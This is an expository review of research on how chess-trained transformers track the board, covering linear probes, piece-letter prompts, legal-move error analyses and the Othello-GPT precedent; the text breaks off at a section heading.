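# How chess-notation transformers track the board: piece-location probes, move legality and edits to the internal position

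## Chess notation, the models and the idea of a probe

A chess-notation transformer is a language model that learns chess only from written records of games. Researchers start with random weights and train the model to predict the next bit of text in the move records of thousands or millions of games. It never receives a picture of the board or a statement of the rules, yet with enough games it comes to play legal moves almost all the time. The natural explanation is that somewhere in its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction) the model keeps a record of where the pieces stand. Since 2021, a small branch of research has examined whether it does, and whether it uses that record to pick moves.

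Interest in these models comes from a wider dispute about language models. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes one view, that a model that predicts text well may have memorised "surface statistics", a long list of correlations with no model of the process behind the text. The other view is that learning to predict text can lead a network to represent that process, forming a "world model". Ordinary prose is poorly suited to settling the dispute because nobody can write down the exact state of the world behind a paragraph. In chess, the moves completely determine the position, and a short program can compute it. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of ten million games for exact board tracking, relies on this property.

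### What the moves leave unstated

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, use a short opening as their example:

e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6

Each group of four characters gives one player's move as a starting square followed by a destination square. White has pushed two central pawns and brought out a knight. Black has pushed a central pawn, brought out a knight and made a small pawn push at the edge of the board. In the example, White next moves a bishop from f1 to b5.

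Toshniwal and colleagues point out that to produce a valid continuation, a model has to infer that White is to move, represent where all the pieces are, pick a white piece that can legally move and choose a legal square for it. None of this is written in the text. The turn follows from the number of moves so far, which is even. The piece locations depend on the starting position, which is also missing from the text, so the model has to infer from many games that a knight starts on g1. White has 36 legal moves here, and 13 of the 16 white pieces can move. The rook on a1 is boxed in, a black pawn blocks the pawn on e4, and a white knight blocks the pawn on f2. A single earlier move can change this count a good deal. If White had not moved the d-pawn, the bishop on c1 would have no moves.

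The contents of the 64 squares make up the board state, but they do not fully determine which moves are legal. The full state also includes the side to move, the castling rights and any chance to capture en passant. A king that has left its square and returned looks the same on the board as one that never moved, but only a king that never moved may castle. An en passant capture is available only on the turn right after an enemy pawn advances two squares. Apart from claims of a draw by repetition, the full state determines every legal move, so a player who knows it doesn't need the earlier moves. A model that reads only moves has the game's full move history and must recover the state from it.

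### SAN and UCI

Two notations dominate this research. Most published games are in Standard Algebraic Notation, or SAN, usually inside a plain-text file format called PGN, which adds move numbers. In SAN the example reads:

1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.d4 h6

A capital letter names the piece (N for knight, no letter for a pawn), and the square is where the piece lands. The four-character version above is UCI notation, named after the Universal Chess Interface, a protocol that connects chess engines to other programs. A UCI move gives the starting square and the destination, with a fifth character only when a pawn promotes, to identify the new piece.

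White's next move is Bb5 in SAN. White has bishops on c1 and f1, and the notation doesn't specify which one moves. The reader has to know from the board that only the bishop on f1 has a clear diagonal to b5. After the move f1 is empty, although "f1" has never appeared in the game record. SAN adds the starting file or rank only when more than one piece of the same type could legally make the move. Here either white knight could go to d2, so that move must be written Nbd2 or Nfd2. To produce the extra letter reliably, a model needs information about the knight that doesn't move. But SAN also marks captures with an x and checks with a plus sign, so it includes some facts about the board that UCI omits.

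In UCI, the bishop move is written f1b5, which gives both squares but not the piece. The model must infer the type of piece from what stands on f1, and since no earlier move mentions f1, it has to rely on the starting position. If the piece has already moved, the inference takes another step. For example, c6 holds a knight because the last piece to arrive there came from b8, where a knight starts. Castling is harder still, because White's kingside castling is written e1g1, which records the king's move but not the rook's move from h1 to f1. An en passant capture removes a pawn from a square that the move does not name.

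Toshniwal and colleagues chose UCI because an experimenter can stop the text after "f1" and see where the model moves the piece on that square, whereas a SAN prompt ending in "B" could refer to either bishop. They also trained some models with RAP (randomly annotated piece type), which puts a piece letter before a fixed share of the moves. Some newer work names the piece in every move. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) encodes each move as four tokens: the piece, the source square, the destination and a flag for special events such as castling or check. A model trained on that text could fill in most squares by finding the last move that mentions them. Accurate tracking from this text would therefore be weaker evidence of inference than the same accuracy from UCI, where the model has to work out what each piece is by following it from its starting square.

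### From tokens to a prediction

A language model reads text in units called tokens, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Toshniwal and colleagues make every square name a single token, so the six moves of the example come to 12 tokens. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, makes every character a token, so the same moves in PGN take 25 tokens, including spaces and move numbers. After each token, the network outputs a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the game.

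On any one example, this objective penalizes probability on a legal move that the player passed over just as it penalizes probability on an illegal one. As a result, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) note in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, next-token training on games between good players gives the model no way to distinguish illegal moves from bad ones. A model may therefore assign a legal move almost no probability because it is a blunder, so an experiment that counts missing legal moves will measure some chess strategy along with board tracking.

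The network turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 or 768 numbers in the models discussed here, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step turns this total into probabilities for the next token.

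In a transformer, information from earlier layers reaches later ones only through the residual stream, at the current token or at previous ones, so researchers look there for a representation of the board. The number of layers is also fixed. A 12-layer network has 12 rounds of computation whether it has read five moves or ninety-five, so it cannot use a separate layer for each move of a long game, as a person might play through the moves one at a time on a real board.

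### Three families of models

Most of the direct evidence on chess comes from three sets of models. All were trained from scratch and are small compared with commercial language models.

| Models | Network | Training games | Text and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshniwal and colleagues | GPT2-small: 12 layers, 768-number vectors, about 85 million parameters | 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 games from the Millionbase collection | UCI, one token per square name, vocabulary of 77 |
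| Karvonen | 8 layers (25 million parameters) or 16 layers (50 million), 512-number vectors | 16 million human games from Lichess | PGN, one token per character, vocabulary of 32 |
| Balogh and Jelasity | GPT-2 design: 12 layers, 768-number vectors, 86 million parameters | Random games: 500,000, 2 million or 10 million. Curated games: Millionbase (500,000), Stockfish (8 million) or Lichess (16 million) | UCI, one token per square name, two or three tokens per move |

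In a 2022 AAAI conference paper, Toshniwal and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's architecture from scratch. Their vocabulary has 77 tokens: the 64 squares, six piece letters for the RAP experiments, four letters for promotions and three technical markers. They discarded games of fewer than 10 or more than 150 moves. Training on the largest set took less than a day on one graphics card.

Karvonen used games from Lichess, a website where anyone can play. The players' average Elo rating was about 1,690, far below master level. The network can read at most 1,023 characters, which covers roughly 92 moves by each side. It predicts one character at a time, so it has to learn to spell moves as well as choose them. Writing "Nf3" takes three predictions, and the first, "N", commits the model to moving a knight.

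Balogh and Jelasity deliberately varied the kind of game. In their random datasets, both sides choose legal moves at random, which leads to positions that no sensible player would reach. They included these games because earlier studies had found that models learn the rules better from random games than from skilled play. In the Stockfish set, which Karvonen had generated, a superhuman engine plays White against engines of varying strength. The largest curated set is the most useful for comparison with older work because it records games from Karvonen's source in Toshniwal's notation.

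There are 24 models, four for each of the six datasets, and each of the four uses a different training recipe. The first recipe is plain next-token prediction. The second changes the target from the next token to the whole set of legal continuations, the third adds a second task, outputting the board, and the fourth combines these two changes. Only the six models trained on plain next-token prediction learned from game text alone, so they are the ones to compare with the other two families.

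### What a probe is

To test whether a network records which piece is on c6, a researcher freezes the network's weights, runs it over several thousand games and saves the residual-stream vector at one chosen layer after each move. A chess program supplies the correct label for each position, such as knight, pawn or empty square. The researcher then trains a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the saved vector, and scores it on games that were not used to train it.

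A linear probe is one of the simplest classifiers. For each possible answer, it multiplies every number in the activation vector by a fitted weight and adds up the results, then picks the answer with the highest total. Geometrically, each answer has a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far the vector extends in that direction.

Researchers deliberately keep the probe simple. Karvonen argues that a linear probe has little capacity and the board is not a linear function of the moves, so a weighted sum cannot track the board by itself. If the probe succeeds on the activations, the network must have done the nonlinear computation. A more complex probe may score higher, but its score is weaker evidence because the probe could be doing some of the computation itself. For this reason, researchers also run the same probe on a network with random weights. Even an untrained network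 preserves some information about which moves occurred, so they look at how much better the probe does on the trained network. Toshniwal and colleagues avoided the problem by testing the model through chess notation, without a separate classifier.

A probe can find information in a network's activations, but it cannot show that the rest of the network uses that information. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) report in *MetaOthello* that recent work has converged on defining a world model as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state behind the data. An accurate probe comes close to showing that a network meets this definition. But the network could meet it and still choose its moves without using the board representation, which would then be only a by-product. To test whether the network uses the representation, researchers have to change the activations and see whether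 the moves change accordingly.

### The Othello precedent

The method that chess researchers now use was developed on Othello. Chess work in 2021 had shown that models appear to track the board, but researchers had not looked for the board inside them. Li and colleagues built on that work and chose Othello because its rules are simpler. Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and a move flips any enemy discs it encloses in a line. The network, Othello-GPT, had 8 layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games could not explain this, since a version trained without one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of just 0.02%. Linear probes for black, white and empty did badly, with an error that never fell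 below 20%, compared with about 27% at best on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer brought the error down to 1.7%, which suggested that the network represented the board in a form that linear probes could not recover. Edits to the activations based on the one-hidden-layer probe changed which moves the network predicted.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes had performed poorly because of how the discs were labelled. When they relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), the accuracy of linear probes on the same network rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. If the network stores "mine" and "yours", a disc is black when it is mine on Black's turn or yours on White's, and a weighted sum cannot express that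 either-or condition. The new directions also made it simple to flip a disc in the internal board by adding a vector to the residual stream. After such edits, the average number of wrong move predictions, judged by the edited board, fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Later work has largely confirmed the linear result. Chawla and colleagues found mine, yours and empty readable in variants of Othello with altered rules, including one in which captured discs disappear. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual interpretation, in which the network first updates its board and then derives the legal moves from it. Nanda and colleagues had already found an exception, since late in the game the correct moves often emerged at an earlier layer than the correct board.

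### Why chess came next

Chess tests board tracking in ways that Othello does not. In Othello, a disc never leaves its square, so the occupied squares are the four central ones plus those already named in the text, and only the colours need tracking. In chess, a square can fill and empty many times in one game, and each of the six piece types moves differently. A chess probe has to choose among 13 possible contents for each square, compared with three in Othello. Karvonen adopted the mine/yours labels for chess, while Balogh and Jelasity kept fixed labels for White and Black.

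The clean Othello results also came from models trained on random games, and human games had given worse results. When Li and colleagues trained a second model on championship games, its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even the non-linear probe misread at least 9.4% of the squares. According to Karvonen, the linear method of 2023 also gave poor results on a model trained on human games. If this were true of human data in general, this line of work would be less relevant to ordinary language models, because they learn from text that people write for a purpose, which resembles championship play far more than random moves.

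But the two Othello datasets differed in size as well as in kind. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) lists 132,588 championship games and 23,796,010 synthetic ones, a ratio of about 1 to 180. Karvonen suspected that the failure with human games was due to having too few of them. Billions of human chess games are available online, and he used 16 million, about 120 times the number in the human Othello set. This could show whether a model can learn a board representation that a probe can read from human games at all, but not why this had failed with human Othello games, because both the game and the amount of data had changed.

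## Asking for a piece's location through the notation

Toshniwal and colleagues inferred the board position from their models' ordinary output. A language model continues the text it receives, so an experimenter can cut off a game record at the right point and treat the next token as an answer about the position.

UCI notation allows one such cut with no preparation. After the six moves of the running example, the experimenter adds "f1", the bishop's square, and checks which destination the model predicts. A prediction of g1 would suggest that the model does not represent the piece as a bishop, because bishops never move sideways, while g2 would suggest that it does not represent the white pawn there.

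But the destination a model predicts depends on more than its record of the board. Training on good games also teaches it where strong players tend to put their bishops. Toshniwal and colleagues wanted to ask only where a piece stands now. They couldn't ask this in plain UCI, because a model trained on it has never seen a token that means "knight".

### Adding piece letters to the training games

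RAP, the random annotation of piece types, supplies the missing letters. The number after the name gives the rate: RAP 15 puts a letter before a random 15% or so of the moves in the training games. The histories used for testing have no letters at all. For comparison, Toshniwal and colleagues also trained an "oracle" called AP (always piece type), which has a letter before every move both in training and at test. The first three moves of the example look like this in each version:

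| Notation | Text in training | Letters in the game history at test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain UCI | e2 e4 e7 e5 g1 f3 | None |
| RAP 15 (one random draw) | e2 e4 P e7 e5 g1 f3 | None |
| RAP 100 | P e2 e4 P e7 e5 N g1 f3 | None |
| AP | P e2 e4 P e7 e5 N g1 f3 | Before every move |

In RAP training text, the token after a piece letter is always the square the piece is leaving. An experimenter can give a RAP model the six plain moves of the example, add the token "N", and read the model's next token as a knight's location. Either f3 or b1 is correct. An answer of g1 would mean the model failed to track the knight's move to f3, and c6 would mean it gave a black knight's location on White's turn. The knight on b1 is harder to find because b1 doesn't appear in the six moves.

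There are two kinds of prompt. Start-Actual uses the letter of the piece type that moved next in the real game, which in the example is B, for the bishop that went from f1 to b5. Start-Other uses the letter of another piece type that could legally move, chosen at random, such as N. Start-Actual answers are scored on exact match, where only f1 is correct, and on legal match, where c1 also counts because the bishop there can move too. Start-Other answers are scored only on legal match, because the next move in the game was made by a different piece type. Both kinds also have an R-precision score, which is the share of the model's top R predictions that are correct, where R is the number of correct squares. A perfect score on the "N" prompt therefore requires the top two predictions to be f3 and b1.

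Toshniwal and colleagues tested on 1,000 game prefixes taken from 50,000 games kept out of training, and checked that none of the prefixes occurred in the training data. Each prefix is 51 to 100 moves long, counting each player's move separately, so the prompts come after roughly 25 to 50 turns per player, when many pieces have moved more than once and others have been captured. They left out prompts about pawns because pawns move in so few ways.

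### Where the models place the pieces

| Training games | Notation | Legal start, type about to move | Legal start, other type | Exact start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | RAP | 91.3% | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| 15,000 | AP | 99.2% | 98.8% | 86.9% |
| 50,000 | RAP | 98.2% | 98.6% | 88.0% |
| 50,000 | AP | 99.9% | 100.0% | 90.2% |
| 200,000 | RAP | 100.0% | 99.6% | 91.8% |
| 200,000 | AP | 99.9% | 99.7% | 91.1% |

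On 1,000 prompts asking for the location of the piece type about to move, the RAP model trained on 15,000 games gave 87 wrong answers, the one trained on 50,000 gave 18, and the one trained on 200,000 gave none. That last result is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.3%. When the prompts asked about other piece types, the model trained on 200,000 games made four errors.

Guessing without any record of the game would get some of these right. White's king often stands on g1 after castling, so answering g1 to every "K" on White's turn would sometimes succeed. Such guesses may account for some of the 91.3% at the smallest size, but they could not produce a perfect score on positions this deep into unseen games, so the model must be getting the locations from the moves.

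AP models have an easier task, because the letters in their history let them look up the type of most pieces that have moved. A RAP model has to infer the type from the chain of moves that brought the piece to its current square. The gap between the two models' scores therefore measures how much having to make that inference lowers performance. The gap is 7.9 points with 15,000 games and 1.7 with 50,000, and it disappears with 200,000.

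The exact-match figures need a different baseline, which is a player who sees the board and picks at random among the legally movable pieces of the named type. This player would pick the piece that actually moved 86.0% of the time, because most prompts leave only one candidate. If no prompt left more than two, about 280 of the 1,000 prompts would offer a choice. On the same assumption, the largest RAP model's score of 91.8% means that it picked the right piece in about 71% of those cases, compared with 50% by chance, an advantage that comes from chess judgement. The smallest RAP model scores 78.8%, below the random baseline, because it sometimes names a square with no suitable piece on it.

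R-precision adds little here. It never differs from the legal-start accuracy by more than about a point, probably because so few squares are correct. When only one is, R is 1 and R-precision equals accuracy. The small differences between the two legal-start columns don't mean much either, since the two sets of prompts cover different mixtures of pieces. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (Toshniwal, 2022), the doctoral thesis that includes the chess work, reports that kings make up 387 of the 1,000 Start-Other prompts but only 130 of the Start-Actual ones.

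### Better predictions from letters that never return

Toshniwal and colleagues introduced RAP to query the model, but it also improved the model's predictions on ordinary games without piece letters. They measured this by perplexity, the standard score for language models. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p over the moves in the test games, where p is the probability the model gave to the move actually played. In UCI, p is the probability of the starting square times that of the destination given the start. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 10 moves. When scoring RAP models, the researchers blocked the piece letters as possible outputs, since plain UCI games never contain them.

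With 15,000 training games, RAP lowered perplexity per move from 23.6 for plain UCI to 15.9. It lowered perplexity from 11.6 to 10.4 with 50,000 games and from 7.7 to 7.4 with 200,000, so the reduction shrank from a third to about 4% as the data grew. Starting from plain UCI with 15,000 games, increasing the training set to 50,000 games lowered perplexity more than adding RAP did.

Toshniwal and colleagues call the result surprising because the letters create a mismatch between training and test. The mismatch is larger than it may look, because RAP models were almost never trained on unlabelled histories as long as those used at test. At an annotation rate of 15%, only about one training game in 4,000 would go 51 moves without a letter, and at 25%, about one in 2.4 million.

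Their explanation is that the letters provide extra supervision for tracking pieces. A letter in the move history can identify the type of piece that moved, and therefore what now stands on the destination square, which makes later moves by that piece easier to learn from. Letters also constrain the next prediction: after "N", the next square must hold a knight, so training directly rewards the model for locating the knights. The model uses the same weights for unlabelled moves, where the destination also depends on the type of piece moving. It can therefore keep the benefit when the letters are removed, provided it has not come to rely on them.

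RAP 100 relies on the piece letters and predicts poorly without them. It trains on exactly the same text as AP, but its test games have no letters, and its perplexity was so high that Toshniwal and colleagues left it off their graph. They tried including letters at rates of 5, 15, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and the best rate was 25% for the two smaller training sets and 15% for the largest. With 15,000 games, even a rate of 50% was better than no letters. Lower rates may suit larger sets because there are more moves to annotate, so the model still gets plenty of letters to learn from while its training text stays closer to the letter-free test games. At its best rate, the small set supplies about 275,000 letters in one pass through the data, and the large set about 2.25 million.

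The benefit also seems to depend on the kind of network. The team tried the same method on LSTMs, an older design that carries a fixed-size memory from token to token, and found no improvement in legal moves with 15,000 games.

### How much a correct answer proves

A RAP model's 100% doesn't measure how well the plain UCI model tracks pieces, because RAP puts piece labels into the network's own training and so changes what it learns. A probe also learns from labels, but the network under study stays frozen while the probe trains. The plain model has never seen a piece letter, so it can't be tested through the notation in this way. At 15,000 training games, the letters cut perplexity by a third. At 200,000 they add little, which suggests that the plain model had learned most of the same tracking from the moves alone. This evidence is indirect, and a direct test of the plain model has to use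 its moves or a probe.

The prompts also test only part of the board. They cover only the side to move and leave out pawns, and an answer counts as correct only if the piece on that square can legally move. In the running example, White has rooks on a1 and h1, but the a1 rook has no legal move, so h1 is the only correct answer to "R" and a1 would be marked wrong. Together, the letters N, B, R, Q and K could confirm seven of the 32 occupied squares in this position.

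The chance of an error somewhere on the board can be much higher than the error rate for a single piece. If the error rate for every piece were 0.4%, the largest model's rate on Start-Other, and errors were independent, a position with 20 pieces would contain at least one error about 8% of the time. Real errors may well cluster in difficult positions, which would leave more boards fully correct, but one question per position isn't enough to tell.

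The prompts give somewhat stronger evidence than a probe that the network uses an internal board when it chooses a move. The answer comes out through the model's own final layer, so the information about the knights must be able to affect its output. But a RAP model has been trained to respond to piece letters, and it could have learned a separate way to do so. After "N", it might find the last square a knight reached in the game so far, without having kept a board up to date along the way. A correct f3 is consistent with either method. Even if the model does keep a board, the answer doesn't show that it uses the same board to pick a destination in an ordinary game.

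### Later uses of the idea

Toshniwal's thesis applied the method to English using Alchemy, a set of short texts about beakers of coloured liquid in which a program can work out the contents of every beaker after each sentence. In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas (not the Li of the Othello work) had fine-tuned BART, a pretrained language model, on these texts and trained a linear probe to read the beakers' contents from it. The probe got 75.0% of individual beakers right and the complete set right in 7.6% of cases. Toshniwal's version, Randomly Added State, inserts a written description of the beakers, with a special marker at each end, before the next sentence in some training examples. At test time, the opening marker prompts the model to describe the beakers, just as "N" prompts the chess model to give a knight's location. This model got 90.1% of beakers right and the complete set right in 49.3%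 of cases.

The Alchemy experiment also tested whether the models used their knowledge of the state. Toshniwal made 100 problems in which the model had to rank 100 candidate next sentences, some of them impossible given what was in the beakers. The original model ranked a possible sentence first in 48% of problems, close to the 46% expected from random choice, while the model trained with state descriptions did so in 74%. A probe could partly read the state from the original model, but Toshniwal concludes in the thesis that the model had most likely not learned to use this knowledge. A simpler possible explanation is that the model had too little knowledge of the state to use, since a probe recovered the full state only 7.6% of the time.

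In a second experiment, Toshniwal fine-tuned GPT-2 on fiction in which an automatic tool had tagged some mentions of a character, linking them to an earlier mention. The tool makes mistakes, but accuracy still rose from 59.1% to 61.3% on LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage.

The team also added a different version of the prompts to BIG-bench, a shared collection of tests for language models, as a chess state-tracking task. *ChessGPT* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes the task as a game prefix in UCI followed by a starting square, with any legal destination as a correct answer. For the prompt "f2f4 d7d5 g1", the correct answers are f3 and h3. This version works on models that have never trained on RAP text, but the answer again depends on rules and habit as well as location, a mixture that the piece letters were meant to remove.

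Feng and colleagues used the task to compare general language models with ChessGPT-Base, a 2.8-billion-parameter model they made by fine-tuning one of those general models, RedPajama, on chess games and writing about chess. On real games, ChessGPT-Base gave a legal destination for 99.5% of short prefixes and 98.1% of long ones, compared with 23.2% and 51.9% for the original RedPajama. RedPajama did better on longer games, whereas a model that gradually lost track of the pieces would be expected to do worse. Longer prompts may help by giving more examples of plausible moves, and pieces often have more legal squares once the board has opened up, so a high score on this task can't be due entirely to tracking.

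The same team also had the models convert a list of UCI moves into FEN, a one-line text description of a position, and scored the output by its similarity to the correct text. ChessGPT-Base scored 95.1% on short games and 85.7% on long ones, so its description of the board got worse with length, while its choice of a legal destination barely changed. The FEN and legal-destination scores are not on the same scale, since a FEN line that is 95% similar to the correct one can still have a piece in the wrong place. The results show that a model can look nearly flawless at tracking one piece but not at tracking the full board. They provide little evidence about what a model learns from game text alone, because ChessGPT-Base was also trained on this conversion.

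More recent chess work has mostly moved away from piece-letter prompts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) names the piece in every move, so its training text is much like that of AP, and a piece token could be used there to ask for a piece's location. Balogh and Jelasity read the board with an extra output head, usually a linear probe. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues stay closer to the original idea in *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025), because they don't need access to a model's activations. They ask a language model for the position and compare the legal moves available there with those in the true position. This comparison emphasizes errors that matter for play, but it can miss others. In the running example, mistaking the boxed-in rook on a1 for a bishop would leave White's legal moves unchanged.

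*Chess-World-Model* goes furthest towards covering the whole board. It credits Toshniwal and colleagues with introducing chess as a test of state tracking, and describes a 2025 benchmark by Cooper, PGN-to-FEN, in which pretrained models must write out the final position of a game. In *Chess-World-Model* itself, a model predicts 75 labels after every move: the contents of the 64 squares and 11 more for the side to move, castling, en passant and the move counters. Its main score counts a position as correct only if all 75 are right. The model is trained directly on the board at every move, which is much more supervision than RAP's occasional letters provide. Its scores therefore measure how well a network can learn to track a game when the board is the target, but don't show how much of the board a network would learn from predicting moves.

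## How often the moves are legal, and how they fail

A model trained on plain UCI can't answer a piece-letter prompt, but its moves can still show how well it tracks the position. An illegal move means that the model has tracked the position incorrectly or has not learned a rule. A legal move is weaker evidence of tracking, because the model can often produce one just by repeating common move patterns.

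### Giving the starting square and reading the destination

Toshniwal and colleagues ran two tests of this kind on the same 1,000 game prefixes used for the piece letters. End-Actual adds the starting square of the piece that moved next in the real game, and the model predicts where the piece goes. In the running example, that square is f1. The bishop there can legally go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6, but only b5, the move played in the game, is an exact match. End-Other adds the square of a different piece, chosen at random from those that can legally move. If that square is f3, the correct answers are the knight's legal destinations: d2, g1, h4, g5 and e5. End-Other has no exact-match score because the chosen piece is not the one that moved next in the real game.

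These are the results for plain UCI:

| Training games | End-Actual, legal | End-Actual, R-precision | End-Other, legal | End-Other, R-precision | Exact move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 61.1% | 65.5% | 57.7% | 26.7% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 80.6% | 85.8% | 78.5% | 42.2% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 85.6% | 91.9% | 83.8% | 52.0% |

Picking at random among a piece's legal destination squares would match the real move 19.6% of the time, which implies roughly five legal squares per prompt. A random guess among the other 63 squares would therefore be legal about 8% of the time. The model trained on 200,000 games gave an illegal destination for 23 of the 1,000 pieces that moved in the real game and for 81 of those that did not.

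R-precision is much lower than legal accuracy here, unlike in the piece-letter tests. For the f1 prompt R is 5, so a perfect score requires the model's top five predictions to be exactly the bishop's five legal squares. The pawn on b7 could immediately capture a bishop on a6, so a model trained on good games gives a6 almost no probability. If one illegal square gets even slightly more, R-precision for this prompt drops to 80%. For the knight on f3, both h4 and g5 lose the piece. A model could encode every rule of chess and still score badly on this measure, so the 85.6% score is weak evidence of how many rules the model has failed to learn. Consistent with this explanation, Balogh and Jelasity found that models trained on random games, where bad moves are as common as good ones, came closer to the true set of legal moves than models trained on curated games.

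The same bias probably makes End-Other harder. A randomly chosen piece always has a legal move but may not have a sensible one. In one of Toshniwal's examples, Black is in check and the queen on c8 has only one legal move, to c7, where White can capture it. The model instead moves the queen to c6.

### What the illegal moves get wrong

Nearly all the illegal predictions fall into three types, which Toshniwal and colleagues call syntax, path-obstruction and pseudo-legal errors. In a syntax error, the piece can't move that way in any position, as when the bishop on f1 goes to g1. In a path-obstruction error, the piece can move in that direction but another piece blocks it, as when a white pawn on g2 keeps the same bishop from reaching h3. A pseudo-legal error leaves the moving side's king in check. Fewer than five predictions per 1,000 are squares that no piece of any type could reach from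 the starting square.

| Training games | Test | Movement errors | Blocked-path errors | Check errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | End-Actual | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 15,000 | End-Other | 173 | 90 | 80 |
| 50,000 | End-Actual | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 50,000 | End-Other | 15 | 54 | 72 |
| 200,000 | End-Actual | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 200,000 | End-Other | 4 | 26 | 49 |

A movement error suggests that the model has mistaken the type of piece on the starting square. These errors fall from 168 to 1 as the training data grow, with most of the drop between 15,000 and 50,000 games. They are about as common in End-Other as in End-Actual, as one would expect if identifying a piece doesn't depend on whether a good player would want to move it. These counts also provide evidence about the plain UCI model, which the piece-letter prompts could not. Trained on 200,000 games without piece labels, that model almost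 always moves a piece in a way that fits its type, even after 50 or more moves.

Blocked-path errors are harder to interpret. The model may have lost track of the pawn on g2, or it may have the pawn in the right place and fail to apply the rule that a bishop can't pass through it. Toshniwal and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their counts can't distinguish them. The errors are concentrated where the path is long. In End-Other, the model trained on 200,000 games ran a rook into an obstacle in 17 of 267 prompts, while a knight, which jumps over other pieces and only has to avoid landing on its own side's, failed in 1 of 131. A longer path has more squares where the model could have missed a piece, but also more squares where it has to apply the rule, so path length doesn't distinguish the two explanations either.

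For check errors, Toshniwal and colleagues sorted the prompts by whether the king was already in check and whether the king was the piece to move. The counts are again for the model trained on 200,000 games:

| Situation | End-Actual errors | End-Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| In check, king moves | 1 of 27 | 2 of 20 |
| In check, another piece moves | 7 of 26 | 16 of 33 |
| Not in check, king moves | 4 of 101 | 31 of 296 |
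| Not in check, another piece moves | 0 of 835 | 0 of 619 |

When a piece other than the king has to answer a check, by capturing the attacker or blocking it, the model fails in 27% of the End-Actual prompts and 48% of the End-Other ones. There are few such prompts, but the model's accuracy on them is far below its 97.7% average. The zeros in the last row don't prove that the model has mastered pins, where a piece can't leave its line without exposing the king. Every prompt names a piece with at least one legal move, so the prompts never include a piece that a pin completely immobilizes.

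End-Other has four times as many check errors as End-Actual, partly because more of its prompts are about kings (318, compared with 130). But if the model had failed in each type of situation only as often as it did in End-Actual, it would have made about 21 check errors in End-Other instead of 49. Most of the difference therefore comes from harder positions or the lack of a sensible move.

Nearly all of RAP's benefit comes from reducing movement errors. With 15,000 games, it cut them from 168 to 20 in End-Actual and raised legal accuracy from 74.0% to 88.4%, while blocked-path errors went from 48 to 58 and check errors from 40 to 38. With 200,000 games, movement errors were already negligible without RAP, and the RAP model's legal accuracy of 97.0% was no better than plain UCI's. The letters RAP adds identify pieces, but whether a path is blocked depends on which squares are occupied, and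 the model can work out nearly all of those from the squares named in the moves. The AP model, which has a letter before every move, made 1 movement error and 99 blocked-path errors after training on the smallest set.

With 15,000 training games, a 24-layer network did worse than the 12-layer one in End-Actual, 67.8% against 74.0%. With 200,000 games, it did slightly better in End-Actual, 98.2% against 97.7%, and clearly better in End-Other, 94.6% against 91.9%. So some of the 12-layer network's remaining errors come from its limited size as well as from limited data.

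### Is "get out of check" one rule or several?

To a chess player, all check errors break one rule: your king must not be under attack after your move. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested how a network learns this rule. They trained transformers on Lichess games with one token per move, and switched off the training signal wherever the side to move was in check, which is about 7% of positions. The replies to check stayed in the network's input, but its predictions of them were never corrected.

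A 64-million-parameter model trained this way put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal if there had been no check, compared with 2% for a model with ordinary training. Among the legal replies alone, its highest-probability move was the one played in 64% of positions, close to the ordinary model's 68% and well above the 30% expected by chance. The model had learned from the rest of chess which replies were good, but not that it had to play one of them.

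Marosi and Antal then removed every game containing a check from the training data and tested models on pairs of positions. In each pair, the same piece has the same two candidate quiet moves, but only one is legal on the first board and only the other on the second. A model that favoured the same move regardless of the board could not be right on both. The model with 9.7 million parameters was right on both in 65% of the pairs and the one with 163 million in 78%, while models with ordinary training reached 93–97%. The models' choices therefore depended on where the pieces stood, even without any examples of check in training. They probably learned this partly from the rule against moving the king onto an attacked square, which also applies when there is no check.

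But training on some kinds of reply to check did not improve the others. A knight's check can't be blocked, so the side in check must move the king or capture the knight. Training the smaller check-free model on 3,072 replies to knight checks raised the probability it gave to legal moves from 57% to 90% on new knight checks, but lowered it from 39% to 35% in positions where every legal reply was a block. Training on a similar number of blocks raised it to 89% in those positions. The network seems to have learned the kinds of reply separately rather than as one general rule, though it was small and the extra training was short.

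This helps explain the 2021 counts. Checks are rare, and replies that move a piece other than the king are rarer still, so 200,000 games contain relatively few examples of them. If the network needs examples of each kind of reply to learn it, errors should persist in those situations. The network could then make a check error even with a perfectly accurate record of the board.

### Limiting how far back the model can look

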